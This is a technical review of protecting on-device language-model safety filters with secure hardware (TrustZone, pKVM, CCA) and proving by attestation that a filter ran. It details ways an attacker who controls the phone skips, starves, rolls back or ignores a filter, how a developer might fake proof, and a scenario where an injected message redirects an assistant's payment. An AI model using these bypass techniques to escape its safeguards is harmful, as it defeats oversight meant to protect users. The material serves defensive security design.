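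Language models are also understudied. Huang and colleagues describe the security of language processing on phones as unexplored, and Tsiatsikas and colleagues counted only five defence papers devoted to language models. The most useful missing experiment would be a fairly simple one in which researchers disable or alter one component at a time in an assistant that runs on a phone, then count how many harmful answers reach the screen. Zhou and colleagues came close to this when they let rejected requests continue through SAFESHIELD, but they tested only that failure and didn't run it on a phone.

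## Can secure hardware protect the model and its filter?

A trusted execution environment (TEE) can stop an attacker who controls Android from rewriting a filter. Whether it also stops the attacker from skipping the filter depends on what else the designer has put in the TEE's protected memory.

### Three ways to divide a phone

Arm, whose processor designs most phones use, offers hardware isolation through TrustZone and the newer Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA). Android adds a third option, the protected virtual machine, which relies more on software.

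TrustZone splits the processor into a normal side, which runs Android and its apps, and a secure side, which runs a small separate operating system and a few trusted apps. The normal side can't access secure memory or devices, but the secure side can access everything. The hardware protects only eight regions of memory, and each must be one unbroken block (Wang, Shi and colleagues, *TZ-LLM*, 2026). Manufacturers usually set the phone to fix the size of these regions at startup, and choose which programs run there. This arrangement suits small jobs such as storing encryption keys.

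A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system. Android can run one alongside the main system and protect it with pKVM, a hypervisor (a program that manages virtual machines) that has more privilege than the kernel. Android's *AVF architecture* explains that when Android starts a protected virtual machine, it gives up some pages of memory, and pKVM stops the kernel from reaching them. Android can then read a page only if the virtual machine explicitly shares it. pKVM also has to block hardware that can read memory directly, such as a storage controller.

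Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) gives the processor a separate area for virtual machines called realms. A table that only the phone's firmware can change assigns each page of memory to one area, and the hardware checks the table whenever a program reads or writes memory. Software in the normal area can create a realm at any time and control when it runs, but can't read its contents.

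In *Bringing Confidential Computing to Android* (2026), Kuhne, Sridhara and colleagues don't count Android's protected virtual machines as a TEE, because a single bug in the hypervisor could expose all of them. The main reply is that the privileged part of pKVM is small, with about 10,000 lines of code compared with 20 million for the Linux kernel, according to Android's *Security* documentation. DEKRA's *Strengthening Digital Trust for IoT Devices* (2025) reports that pKVM passed the company's evaluation at SESIP Level 5, which tests resistance to skilled and well-funded attackers. This is good evidence that pKVM is secure, but some phones use other hypervisors, and the certificate doesn't cover a filter that runs inside the virtual machine.

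Most phones already have TrustZone, but fewer support protected virtual machines. Android Authority's *Android 15's virtual machine mandate is aimed at improving security* (2024) counted 361 models that supported Android's virtualization framework in November 2024, including every Pixel since the Pixel 6 but no Samsung phone. A phone can support the framework without supporting protected virtual machines, so 361 is an upper limit on the number of models that supported them at the time. Google has since required the framework on new chips that launch with Android 15. No phone with CCA was on sale when Kuhne and colleagues published in June 2026, so they had to test their design on an emulator and an older board.

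A phone may have one of these features without using it for AI. In *Android's pKVM Becomes First Globally Certified Software*, Google says that pKVM can now support on-device AI, but doesn't say that Gemini Nano or its filters run in a protected virtual machine.

### Fitting a language model into TrustZone

A language model needs far more memory than the programs TrustZone was built for. The Llama-3-8B model takes up about 8 GB when quantized to 8 bits. *FlexServe* reports that a OnePlus 12 with 16 GB of memory was using 8.8 GB just after it started, although Android can free some of that. If the phone permanently reserved 8 GB for the secure side, its other apps would run worse. In one test on a development board with 16 GB, reserving memory this way cut a database's speed by 43%.

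The alternative is to reserve secure memory only when someone uses the model, but this makes the user wait. Wang and colleagues measured 11.6 seconds of preparation before Llama-3-8B could start on a prompt. Starting the software took 2.3 seconds, and decrypting the weights took 0.9. Clearing an unbroken block of memory took up to 4.2 seconds, because the kernel had to move other programs' data. Reading the model file from storage accounted for most of the rest. Processing a 512-token prompt then took another 164 seconds, because the secure side couldn't use the AI accelerator.

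TZ-LLM, the system that Wang and colleagues built, shortens both delays.

#### Loading in a pipeline

A language model uses its layers in a fixed order, so TZ-LLM can prepare later layers while the model computes the current one. It reserves memory for them, reads their encrypted weights and decrypts them. Suppose a model has four layers, and each takes one second to load and one second to compute. Loading every layer before computing would take eight seconds in total. With a pipeline, the total is five seconds, because only the first layer's loading time adds to the four seconds of computation.

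TZ-LLM can remove even that delay by keeping the first layers in secure memory after the model answers. When other apps need memory, it releases the last layers first, so the memory it still holds stays in one continuous block. This works less well for models that use only some of their weights for each token, because TZ-LLM still loads all the weights.

#### Sharing the accelerator

Both the normal and secure sides of the phone must be able to use the AI accelerator, since ordinary apps use it for jobs such as improving photos. Its driver, the software that operates it, has about 60,000 lines of code on the test board. Copying it to the secure side would greatly enlarge the trusted computing base. TZ-LLM leaves the full driver on the normal side, where it handles the job queue and the power supply, and adds a secure driver of about 1,000 lines that only runs jobs.

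When the model needs the accelerator, the secure driver places an empty job in the normal driver's queue. When that job's turn comes, the normal driver hands over the accelerator. The secure driver then blocks the normal side from controlling the accelerator, waits for any earlier job to finish, and only then lets the accelerator read secure memory. It also checks that the job is genuine, hasn't already run and is next in order, because a compromised kernel could replay or reorder jobs. Afterwards, the secure driver hands the accelerator back.

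#### What it costs

Wang and colleagues tested four models, with 1.1 to 8 billion parameters, on a development board with 16 GB of memory. They measured the time to the first token, which is roughly how long a user waits for an answer to begin. TZ-LLM cut this time by 76% to 91% compared with a simple TrustZone design without the pipeline or the accelerator.

The comparison with an unprotected model matters more to a phone maker. If the unprotected model also had to load from storage, TZ-LLM took 5% to 28% longer to start answering on three sets of realistic prompts, and up to 55% longer on artificial prompts of 128 tokens. If the unprotected model was already in memory, the overhead reached 8.5 times in the worst case, mainly because a short prompt requires little computation that can run while the protected model loads. Once an answer had begun, TZ-LLM produced tokens 1% to 5% more slowly.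 Other apps ran up to 6.7% more slowly while TZ-LLM was preparing to answer.

The weights still take up as much memory as they would without protection, from 1.0 GB for the smallest model to 7.9 GB for the largest. TZ-LLM only reduces how long they occupy it. A separate guard model such as Meta's compressed Llama Guard, at 440 MB, would add about 13% to the 3.3 GB that Qwen2.5-3B needed in these tests. Reading it at the board's speed of 2 GB per second would take roughly a fifth of a second, which seems acceptable, but Wang and colleagues didn't test a guard model.

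### FlexServe and AgenTEE

*FlexServe* avoids TrustZone's need for an unbroken block of memory. It runs the model on the secure side but keeps the weights in ordinary memory, which a small hypervisor hides from the kernel one page at a time. Claiming 8 GB this way took 0.57 seconds, against 6.44 seconds for an unbroken block. The kernel can reclaim pages for other apps once the secure side has erased or encrypted their contents. When the model is idle, FlexServe turns off the hypervisor's protection to avoid slowing other apps.

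On average, FlexServe produced its first token 10 times as fast as a simple TrustZone design, and 2.4 times as fast as one with a pipeline and access to the accelerator. The second design resembles TZ-LLM, but the tests didn't include TZ-LLM. FlexServe can also keep parts of several models in memory, which would suit a phone that runs a guard model alongside the main one.

*AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) is designed for AI agents that combine one company's model with another's instructions and a third's app, where the companies may not trust one another. It puts each part in its own realm and connects the realms through memory that Android can't read. Each company sends its secrets only after confirming what its realm is running.

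| Design | Assumed attacker | Hardware | What it isolates | Reported cost compared with no protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TZ-LLM | Someone who controls the normal side, or another trusted app, and wants to steal the weights | TrustZone | The whole model and the program that runs it | First token 5% to 28% later on realistic prompts. Later tokens 1% to 5% slower |
| FlexServe | Someone who controls the kernel and wants to steal or alter weights, inputs or outputs | TrustZone and a small hypervisor | The same, with memory that Android can reclaim | Tokens about 3% slower on average. Other apps keep 97.2% of their speed |
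| AgenTEE | Android, or any of the companies involved, trying to learn another's secrets | CCA, on a prototype board | Agent, model and third-party apps, each in its own realm | Under 5.15% from request to answer |

Abdollahi and colleagues ran all of their AgenTEE tests on the board's main processor because their realms couldn't use an accelerator. A chatbot with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model took 278 seconds to answer without protection and 290 seconds with it. The extra 12 seconds is a small percentage of nearly five minutes, but it would more than double a ten-second answer. An accelerator would probably reduce the extra time too, though these tests don't show by how much. The model's part of the work, measured separately, slowed by up to 6.57%. The results suggest that dividing an agent among several realms adds little overhead compared with using ordinary virtual machines, since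 that difference was at most about 2.5%.

### Keeping a model secret doesn't make anyone call the filter

None of the three studies tested a safety filter. TZ-LLM is designed to stop people from copying a company's weights, and AgenTEE protects several companies' secrets from each other. These goals overlap with the requirements for protecting a filter. To keep the weights secret, TZ-LLM also has to stop an attacker from tampering with the program that runs the model, and it verifies the weights it loads. FlexServe is explicitly designed to protect against altered weights. A guard model inside any of these systems would therefore be hard to alter.

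These protections only prevent changes to the guard model, and an attacker may just need to stop it from running. Wang and colleagues exclude this kind of attack, called denial of service, because stopping a model doesn't reveal its weights. That is reasonable when the goal is secrecy, but stopping a filter could bypass it completely if the app shows the answer anyway when no verdict arrives. Android's documentation on protected virtual machines also excludes denial of service. The hypervisor stops the main system from reading the virtual machine's memory, but the main system controls when the virtual machine runs, so a malicious main system can keep it from ever running.

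The filter is therefore safe to rely on only if stopping it also stops the answer. That depends on where the main model runs.

### Where to put the filter

Suppose again that someone wants help with a threatening letter, and that an attacker fully controls Android but can't break into the protected area. The attacker might be the phone's owner, or malware working against the owner.

#### Filter inside, model outside

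The least demanding arrangement puts only the filter in the TEE. *LiteLMGuard*'s classifier has 15 million parameters, so it might fit in the memory that manufacturers already reserve. The attacker can't change the filter's weights, threshold or copy of the policy.

But the attacker can still bypass the filter, however accurate it is, because Android runs the main model and passes text between the model, the filter and the screen. Android can send the filter a harmless request while sending the model the one about the letter, or it can discard an "unsafe" verdict.

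*Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* (2026) proposes moving the part that enforces the policy into a TEE too. Before the model chooses each token, EHV rules out the ones the policy forbids, rather than checking the finished answer. The policy is a formal grammar that lists every action an agent may take. This could work well for an agent that can only do a few things, such as reading a calendar or drafting an email. A grammar is much less use for free text, since a threatening letter can follow the same grammar as a friendly one. If the model runs outside the TEE, an attacker who controls Android can also choose the tokens without applying the policy.

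This arrangement is still useful when a system the attacker can't control depends on the filter's verdict, such as a server that accepts only messages with a signed statement that the filter ran. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) develops this idea for agents.

#### Model and filter both inside

In the second arrangement, the main model's weights exist in readable form only in the TEE. Each request enters the TEE, where a short piece of enforcing code runs the input check, then the model, then the output check, and releases the answer or a refusal. The model has no other way to send out text, so an attacker who stops the filter gets no answer.

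For this protection to work, the secure hardware has to hold more than the weights. If Android chose each token or assembled the prompt after the input check, an attacker could bypass the filter again. The model's working memory of the conversation must also stay inside. Abdollahi and colleagues point out that someone who can alter this memory may get past a policy without changing the visible prompt.

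The attacker can still change a request before it enters the TEE and change the answer after it leaves. *FlexServe* acknowledges that a compromised kernel can do both to an ordinary app that uses the protected model. The kernel can also rewrite the app to skip verifying the signed proof that FlexServe attaches to each answer. The attacker can also bypass the protected model and show the user another model's answers. A device's owner can keep rewording a request until the filter misses it.

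An attacker might also install an older version of the filter that has a known flaw. A signature check wouldn't prevent this, because the old version's signature is still valid. Google's *Android Security Paper* (2026) describes a service called Secretkeeper that releases a protected virtual machine's stored secrets only to the original version or an authorised upgrade. If the key to the main model were one of those secrets, an outdated filter couldn't unlock the model. Kuhne and colleagues call this rollback protection experimental.

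Keeping the model's weights secret inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) helps enforce the filter, because a device owner who could copy the weights out could run the model without the filter. This doesn't help if the weights are already public.

#### A protected path to the screen

The third arrangement adds a direct connection between the TEE and the screen, so Android can't replace an approved answer before it is displayed. The designer would also need to protect the keyboard to stop the attacker from altering what the user types.

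None of the three systems provides this. AgenTEE leaves its user interface in Android and assumes that users trust their own devices. FlexServe comes closest, because it protects both the request and the answer when another program on the secure side makes the request. But that program would still need its own way to reach the screen.

Even with a protected path, the attacker can keep the assistant from opening, or can show a convincing imitation of it with other text. To tell the difference, the user would need a sign that only the secure side can display, such as a dedicated light, and would have to notice when it was missing.

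| Arrangement | What an attacker who controls Android can't do | What the attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Filter inside, model outside | Alter the filter | Skip it, send it different text, ignore its verdict, or stop it and use the model anyway |
| Model and filter both inside | Get unchecked answers from the protected model | Alter requests and displayed answers, substitute another model, try many wordings, or stop the assistant |
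| Both inside, with a protected path to the screen | Also alter an approved answer before the user sees it | Imitate the assistant, try many wordings, or stop it. Alter requests too, if the keyboard isn't protected |

The third arrangement is the strongest, but it may not be worth the trouble if the filter is meant to restrain an unwilling owner, because the second achieves almost as much. An owner who changes an approved answer on the screen gains nothing, since they already had any text they add. Protecting the path to the screen matters when malware is deceiving an owner who wants the filter, for instance by hiding its warning about a fraudulent payment request. The first arrangement is the easiest to build, but it does little against either attacker unless someone outside the phone enforces the filter's verdict.

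### Objections, and how designers answer them

#### More code in the most privileged place

A bug on TrustZone's secure side can do more harm than a bug in an app, because the secure side can access the whole phone. TZ-LLM puts an entire program for running language models on the secure side, where it has to process prompts an attacker may have written.

Wang and colleagues limit what a compromised program could reach. They added only 112 lines of code to a secure operating system of about 17,000 lines, and gave the accelerator's secure driver no special privileges. If an attacker takes over the program that runs the model, the secure operating system still keeps it out of other trusted apps' memory. This protects the phone's banking keys, but not a filter that shares the compromised program's memory. A designer could put the filter's enforcement code in its own trusted app, or in a separate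 realm, following AgenTEE's example. A flaw in the model's program might then corrupt a draft, but the draft would still have to pass the output check.

Google argues that a protected virtual machine doesn't need TrustZone's high privileges, so a flaw inside it exposes less. Kuhne and colleagues reply that the hypervisor underneath has such privileges and can read the memory of Android and every protected virtual machine. With CCA, the equivalent component is a monitor that Abdollahi and colleagues put at about 27,000 lines of code, and the much larger hypervisor no longer has to be trusted.

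#### Side channels

All three studies exclude side-channel attacks, such as timing attacks, from their threat models. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that TZ-LLM exposes to Android the size of each block of weights and the running time of each accelerator job. They argue that this could reveal a model's structure but not its weights, and suggest adding dummy work to disguise it.

Such a leak from a filter might reveal to Android that a request was blocked, because a refusal at the input check takes much less time than an answer. This would compromise the user's privacy but wouldn't let the request through. A leak of the key that decrypts the weights would be far worse, since the attacker could then run the model without the filter.

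#### Physical attacks

An unwilling owner can open the phone. TrustZone doesn't require the phone to encrypt its memory, so with the right equipment the owner may be able to read the weights from the memory chips. Wang and colleagues leave this problem to future hardware. Kuhne and colleagues include such attacks in their threat model, and propose running Android's protected virtual machines as realms, because CCA can encrypt each realm's memory with a different key. Until phones have chips that support this encryption, the practical protection is that few owners would go to this much trouble for an unfiltered answer when they could download another model.

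#### Dependence on the manufacturer

An independent developer who wants to run a chat app's filter in secure hardware has to persuade Google or a phone maker to provide the protection. On Android, only apps signed with the platform's own key can request permission to create protected virtual machines, and those machines start only from system images signed by Google or the device's maker. TrustZone is usually just as closed to outside developers. These restrictions keep malware out of the protected area.

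Google replies that pKVM is open source, so manufacturers can share one well-tested foundation and outsiders can inspect it. Google also plans to require manufacturers to use isolation certified to the same standard for some security functions. Kuhne and colleagues prefer CCA partly because the isolation would then depend on firmware from Arm and the device's maker instead of a hypervisor that ships with Android. The user would still have to trust a company, though a different one. CCA would give other developers more freedom because realms can run ordinary software, but a phone maker could still restrict who may create them.

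If the manufacturer allows it, the owner can also unlock the bootloader and replace pKVM itself. But unlocking erases the user's data and makes the virtual machine's private data unusable. If that private data included the only key to the model, the owner would gain full control of the phone but lose the protected model and its filter.

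## Can a device prove that the filter ran?

A person or server elsewhere can't see whether a filter inside secure hardware is working, but attestation can give them evidence. Researchers have produced signed proof that a particular filter program on a cloud server handled a particular answer. Attestation on ordinary phones is weaker. It provides evidence that a genuine app is running on a device that appears intact.

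### How Proof-of-Guardrail works

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, by Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), describes the server system. The system is for people who use an AI agent that a stranger runs online, such as a Telegram bot. The developer claims that a publicly available safety filter checks everything the bot writes, but users can't look inside the server, and the developer doesn't want to publish the bot's private instructions.

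The proof depends on hashes. A hash is a short string calculated from some data, and in practice any change to the data produces a different string. The system works as follows:

1. The developer puts the filter inside a wrapper program whose source code is public. Everything that enters or leaves the agent has to pass through this program.
2. The server loads the program into a TEE, which measures it by computing its hash, *m*.
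3. The developer adds the private agent, which *m* doesn't cover.
4. A user sends an input *x*. The program runs the agent and the filter, produces a response *r*, and computes *d* = Hash(*x*, *r*).
5. The TEE signs a document containing *m* and *d*, with a key that the developer can't reach.

The user then checks that the signature is valid under the certificate that the TEE's supplier publishes, that *m* matches the hash of the public program, and that *d* matches the hash of the messages the user sent and received.

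The TEE signs whatever value the program supplies as *d*. The user can rely on that value only because *m* identifies the program and anyone can read in the program's source code that it filters the response before hashing it.

### One exchange, and three attempts to cheat

Suppose a user asks a bot, "Can I take these two medicines together?" and it answers, "Ask a pharmacist first." The signed document contains *m* = 7f3a and *d* = 91c4 (real hashes are much longer). The user hashes the public program and gets 7f3a, then hashes the question and answer and gets 91c4. The signature is also valid, so all three tests pass.

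If the developer weakens the filter by raising the score at which it blocks an answer, the TEE measures the altered program as b208. The signature is still valid because the TEE did sign b208, but that value doesn't match the 7f3a the user expected. It no longer matters whether *d* matches, since an altered program could put anything there.

Next, the developer restores the filter but changes the answer to "Yes, that's fine" after it leaves the TEE. The signature and *m* both pass. But the user hashes the new answer with the question and gets 2e75, which doesn't match the signed 91c4.

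Finally, the developer tries to hide this by writing 2e75 into the document. Now *d* matches, but the signature isn't valid for the altered document, and the developer doesn't have the key needed to make a new one.

| What the developer changes | Signature | *m* | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Valid | Matches | Matches |
| The filter program | Valid | Doesn't match | Irrelevant |
| The response | Valid | Matches | Doesn't match |
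| The response, and *d* in the signed document | Invalid | Matches | Matches |

Jin and colleagues simulated this kind of tampering by changing a line of the filter's code 10 times, a random byte of the document 100 times and the response 100 times. Verification caught every change. This mainly confirms that they programmed the system correctly, since correctly implemented cryptography should catch these changes.

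### What it costs

The tests used OpenClaw agents in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, a TEE for cloud servers. Running the filter and generating answers took 25% to 38% longer than on an ordinary server. In the content-safety test, for example, the time for a filter check rose from 421 to 547 milliseconds, and the time for an answer rose from 2.05 to 2.83 seconds. Each attestation added about 100 milliseconds, and the user could verify it in 5 milliseconds. In total, a check, an answer and an attestation took about 3.5 seconds, compared with 2.5 seconds for a check and an answer without the TEE.

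The server cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times as much as a small ordinary server that could run the same agent. Over a 30-day month, that is about $138 instead of $7.50. Most of the difference pays for memory, because the TEE has to hold its own Linux kernel and all the software the filter needs. A developer who already rents a large server would pay a smaller premium.

### What a valid proof leaves open

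The content-safety filter, Llama Guard 3-8B, missed 46 of every 100 unsafe cases (recall 0.54), and an unsafe answer it missed could still carry a valid proof. About four in ten of its "unsafe" labels were wrong (precision 0.59). Jin and colleagues warn that developers shouldn't advertise proof that a filter ran as proof of safety.

Because the filter is public, a malicious developer can also keep adjusting the private agent until its misleading answers pass. Hiding the filter would make this harder, but then users could not compute *m* themselves.

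Even a genuine measurement only identifies a program. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), which applies attestation to services that relay AI requests, points out that somebody still has to audit the source code. The build must also be reproducible, so that anyone who compiles the same source gets exactly the same file. Otherwise users can't connect the code they read with the hash that the hardware signed. The user's verification software is also part of the trusted computing base, because a verifier that accepts the wrong *m* makes the proof worthless.

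The measurement also did not cover the agent's model or Llama Guard, because neither ran inside the TEE. The wrapper program sent text to outside services that ran both models, so *m* showed how the program requested a verdict and how it used the reply, but not which weights produced the verdict. Jin and colleagues leave each user to decide whether to trust those services.

Small changes to the protocol can weaken it further. The full design produces a proof for every answer, but in a demonstration on Telegram, the bot provided one when a user asked or when it classified the question as important. A developer could therefore use an unfiltered copy of the bot for everyone who didn't ask. The hash in the demonstration also omitted *x*, so a developer could attach a genuine answer to a different question. "Yes, that's fine" might originally have been about two other medicines. The bot's reply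 included a line saying that the TEE had been verified, but any bot can print that line, so a user has to run the three tests with separate software.

### Who checks the proof?

A proof that the filter ran has an effect only if someone checks it and can refuse something when the check fails. In the medicine example, the user can ignore the advice or choose another bot.

A server can do the same for a phone. Suppose a school's messaging service accepts a message only with proof that the school's filter has checked it. A pupil who disables the filter can still read whatever the phone's model writes, but can't send it through the service. The service must require proof for every message, because otherwise a pupil could retype the model's answer and present it as their own.

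But if a phone's owner turns the filter off and asks the model for a threatening letter, the owner can print the letter without a certificate that the filter ran. Better cryptography wouldn't help, because the owner is the only recipient, already knows that no filter ran, and doesn't want to reject the answer.

A proof is more useful to someone who buys a used phone and wants its filter to work, because it could reveal that a reseller had altered the filter. The buyer should check the proof on a different device, since whoever altered the filter could also have made the phone display a false "verified" message.

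Attestation can still restrain an owner who doesn't want the filter if a server, or the phone's own hardware, withholds the model's decryption key until the right filter has loaded. The phone then doesn't have to prove anything about each answer.

### AttestLLM: is this the authorised model?

A reseller might replace the model on a device before selling it. *AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way for the device's maker to detect this and stop the replacement from running.

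The maker adjusts the weights slightly to embed a watermark, a hidden pattern of 20 bits per layer on average. It also stores secret test inputs in encrypted form. When an authorised layer processes these inputs, a secret calculation on its output recovers the right pattern. The model runs in ordinary memory, but at regular intervals the TEE copies a few randomly chosen layers into protected memory and tests their watermarks. If any bit is wrong, the TEE blocks the model and resets the device.

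Testing only a few layers saves time but can miss a change. If a model has *L* layers, someone has altered *t* of them, and the TEE tests *k* layers in each of *n* rounds, the chance that every round misses the change is

[C(*L* − *t*, *k*) / C(*L*, *k*)]ⁿ,

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* layers from *a*. For Qwen3-8B, *L* = 36 and *k* = 4. If someone has altered four layers, one round misses all of them 61% of the time. The default is one round per 100 tokens, so a conversation of 1,000 tokens has ten rounds, and the chance of escaping all of them is 0.7%.

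The protection is weaker for short answers. A 200-token threatening letter would trigger only two rounds, and both would miss the four altered layers 37% of the time. If only one layer had changed, even ten rounds would miss it 31% of the time. A completely replaced model would fail the first round.

The formula assumes that altering a layer damages its watermark. This was true of the layers that Zhang and colleagues retrained, but they didn't test very small changes, such as those that weakened refusals in Karamat and Chamon's simulation. AttestLLM also monitors the model's memory while it runs, which should catch some changes that the sampling misses.

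On an Arm device running Android 13, the checks made each token take 8.3% longer on average for 8-bit models and 9.3% longer for 4-bit models. They also increased energy use by about 7%. Every watermarked model passed, and every model without a watermark failed.

AttestLLM assumes that the operating system is trustworthy, partly because it relies on the system to report which memory holds the model. That assumption may be reasonable when a reseller swaps the model and leaves the system alone, but it doesn't cover cases where the device's owner or malware controls the system. Passing the check also doesn't show whether an app sent the model's answer to a filter or followed the filter's decision.

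### KNOX: what did the agent do?

*KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) records both a check's verdict and what happened next. It is designed to let regulators test an AI agent before it goes on sale, without seeing the developer's model weights. It runs on servers with TEEs in both the main processor and the graphics chip.

A planning model reads the user's request and lists the actions that the agent should need, along with the rules that apply. A reference monitor compares each action the agent proposes with this list and blocks any that don't match. It then adds the action and its verdict to a log, in which each hash depends on the one before:

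*hᵢ* = Hash(*hᵢ₋₁*, *i*, entry *i*).

The TEE signs a value that includes the log's last hash. Suppose the agent tried to email a customer's details to a stranger, and the monitor blocked it. If the developer later deleted the log entry for that attempt, every later hash would change, and the log would no longer match the signature.

Recording and signing added less than 1% to the running time, not counting the overhead of the TEE itself. When the monitor only compared actions with the list, it made no mistakes in the tests. Deciding whether an action broke privacy law required a language model as a judge. The judge blocked 82% to 100% of the disclosures that broke the rules, depending on which model was acting as the agent, and allowed 90% to 96% of lawful ones. The log accurately proves what the judge decided, even when the decision was wrong.

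KNOX's monitor can't inspect operations that take place inside a tool, so KNOX also restricts what the agent can ask the operating system to do. In a test with 100 cases, the monitor alone prevented 74% of the forbidden operations, and the monitor and the restrictions together prevented all of them. But the hardware's signature can't confirm that the restrictions were in place. Duddu and colleagues suggest a fix but leave it to future work.

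They also exclude attacks by anyone with physical access to the server. That is reasonable in a guarded data centre, but a phone's owner always has physical access to the phone.

### Signatures from the provider

A provider that runs a model on its own server can sign the model's output, so the user's device doesn't need a TEE. In *Rewriting the Response Path*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) designed such a scheme, called sign-c, for agents that reach a provider through a relay, a third-party service that forwards requests and is often used to save money. The relay can read and change everything that passes through it.

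The provider signs the tool calls, which determine what the agent does, together with a hash of the user's request and the position in the conversation. A small program on the user's machine verifies the signature before the agent acts. Relays often make harmless changes to spacing or the order of fields, so both sides convert the tool calls to a standard form before hashing them. In tests, sign-c rejected every altered response and accepted all 694 genuine ones. It added about 3 milliseconds to requests that typically took 18 seconds.

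The signature proves where a tool call came from, but a dangerous tool call from the provider would also have a valid signature. If the provider signed only output that had passed its own filter, the signature would give users who trust the provider some evidence that the filter ran. Sign-c leaves ordinary text unsigned, because signed text would be falsely rejected if a relay reformatted it. A relay could still rewrite an answer in a chat app.

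Users also need to get the provider's key, and the rule that every response must be signed, through a channel the relay doesn't control. Otherwise the relay could remove the signature or substitute its own key. When the model runs on the phone, there is no remote provider to sign the responses.

### App and device checks from Google and Apple

Google and Apple offer attestation services that help an app's server check whether a request came from a genuine copy of the app, but neither service reports whether a safety filter ran.

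Google's service is the Play Integrity API. According to the *Overview of the Play Integrity API*, the API's verdict covers whether Google Play recognises the app as unmodified, whether the user got it from Google Play, and whether the device is genuine and certified. The app can include a hash of its request, much like *d* in Proof-of-Guardrail, so that the server can detect later changes to the request. *Make a standard API request* gives a game reporting a player's score as an example.

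Google's *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices* defines three levels of device integrity, in force since May 2025:

- **Basic** means a physical Android device with a suitable hardware-protected key. Its owner may have unlocked the bootloader or gained root access.
- **Device** means a locked bootloader and a certified operating system from the manufacturer.
- **Strong** adds security updates from the past year.

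For a filter in AICore, the device level is more useful than the basic level, because the filter depends on an intact operating system. The strong level protects better against known flaws, but it excludes people with genuine phones that are out of date. When Google added the update requirement, it estimated that strong verdicts would fall by about 14.5%.

The API only returns a verdict, so the developer's server has to read it and respond to it, including by blocking anything that should be blocked. The process needs a network connection. By default, an app can make 10,000 requests a day across all its users, so an app with 10,000 daily users could check each of them only once a day.

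Google advises developers not to rely on the Play Integrity API alone, partly because someone can use a verdict from an intact phone to vouch for activity on another device. *Assessing the Security Coverage of the Google Play Integrity API on Android*, a small laboratory study by Vargas, Gaspar and colleagues, found that the API correctly flagged rooted phones and repackaged apps, but its verdicts didn't change when the researchers manipulated an app while it was running. They could also stop the app from requesting a verdict, so a server has to refuse any request that arrives without a verdict.

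Apple's equivalent is App Attest. Apple's *Validating apps that connect to your server* explains that the app creates a key on the device, and Apple certifies that the key belongs to a genuine copy of the app. When the server later sends a random challenge, the app uses the key to sign the challenge and its request together. A counter rises with each signature, which helps the server reject old signatures. The server can also check the app's version, so a developer could refuse a version whose filter had a known flaw.

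App Attest provides less evidence about the operating system and "can't definitively pinpoint a device with a compromised operating system", according to Apple's *DeviceCheck* documentation. But Apple gives developers an approximate count of the keys a device has attested in the past 30 days. Apple's *Secure your apps with App Attest* (2026) explains that a high count can reveal a compromised device that is providing attestations for many altered apps.

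A developer could combine either service with a local filter by having the app include the filter's verdict in the request. The server could then verify that a "safe" verdict came from an app that passed the check, but not that the filter produced it, because someone might have manipulated the app while it was running. In Proof-of-Guardrail, the TEE protects the program until the program has computed *d*.

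| System | What a valid result establishes | What the verifier has to trust | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-Guardrail | A known filter program handled this input and response | The cloud provider's TEE, and the services that run the models | Cloud server |
| AttestLLM | The sampled layers have the authorised model's watermark | The TEE and the operating system | Test device with Android |
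| KNOX | The log of actions and verdicts is complete and unaltered | The TEEs, the model that judges legality, and the server's physical security | Servers |
| sign-c | The provider sent these tool calls in reply to this request | The provider, and the channel that delivered its key | Provider's server and user's computer |
| Play Integrity | A recognised app made the request on a device that meets the chosen level | Google, and the app's behaviour while it runs | Android devices |
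| App Attest | A key belonging to a genuine copy of the app signed the request | Apple, the operating system, and the app's behaviour while it runs | Apple devices |

### Could a phone do what the server did?

A phone version of Proof-of-Guardrail would need to run the model and the filter inside a TEE, include the guard model's weights in the measurement, and sign a hash of each input and response. FlexServe already attaches a signed proof to each answer from a protected model, so a developer could try adding a filter to the code the proof covers. The server results don't show how fast this would be on a phone.

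Physical access would also be a bigger problem for phones than for Amazon's servers. An owner who extracted a phone's signing key could produce valid signatures for answers that no filter had checked, and share the key with others. The platform's operator would then have to revoke the key. Google already tells developers to prepare their servers for revoked device keys, but a revocation protects only verifiers that have received it.

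## Which checks belong on the device and which on a server?

A check can stop someone only if whatever enforces it controls something that person needs. A server controls the answers of the model it runs, and a bank controls the money in an account. An app controls much less, because the phone's owner already has the model and can change the app. Where a check belongs therefore depends on what it has to stop, and one assistant may need checks in several places.

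### Rules for passing text between components

Schwarz proposes seven design principles for software built around a language model, aimed mainly at unchecked trust between components. Three of his recommendations matter most for an assistant on a phone.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to pay a friend back for dinner. While looking for the amount, the assistant reads a message in which a scammer tells it to use a different account.

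Under *provenance enforcement*, every piece of text carries a label recording where it came from and how far to trust it. The app would label the request as the owner's and the message as a stranger's. The label has to carry over to any text produced from the original, so a summary of the stranger's message still counts as a stranger's text.

*Context sealing* stops less trusted text from overriding more trusted text. A message could supply a fact, such as the price of the meal, but couldn't change the rules about payments. Schwarz would also put a time limit on any rule the assistant stores, so that an instruction planted today doesn't take effect next month.

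*Plan revalidation* means checking an action just before the assistant takes it. Code outside the model compares the proposed payment with rules that nothing in the conversation can change. For sensitive actions such as payments, Schwarz recommends that a person approve the plan too.

His tests are better evidence for the problem than for these solutions. In August and September 2025, he sent text prompts to three hosted models that are now old: DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o. When structured data contained an instruction, the models produced output that acted on it in 99% to 100% of trials. Other results varied widely. When a user declared a new rule mid-conversation, Gemini treated it as binding every time, DeepSeek did so in 32% of trials, and GPT-4o never did. This variation suggests that providers can reduce the problem, though the tests don't show what GPT-4o's developers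 did differently.

Schwarz gives figures for 26 of his 41 risk patterns. The other 15 include some of the most relevant to a phone assistant, such as prompts altered on the user's device and components that trust each other without checks. None of the models he tested had tools, so no test involved a real payment. In one of his scenarios, much like the dinner example, an email leads an assistant to change the account in a payment draft, but he describes this scenario as theoretical.

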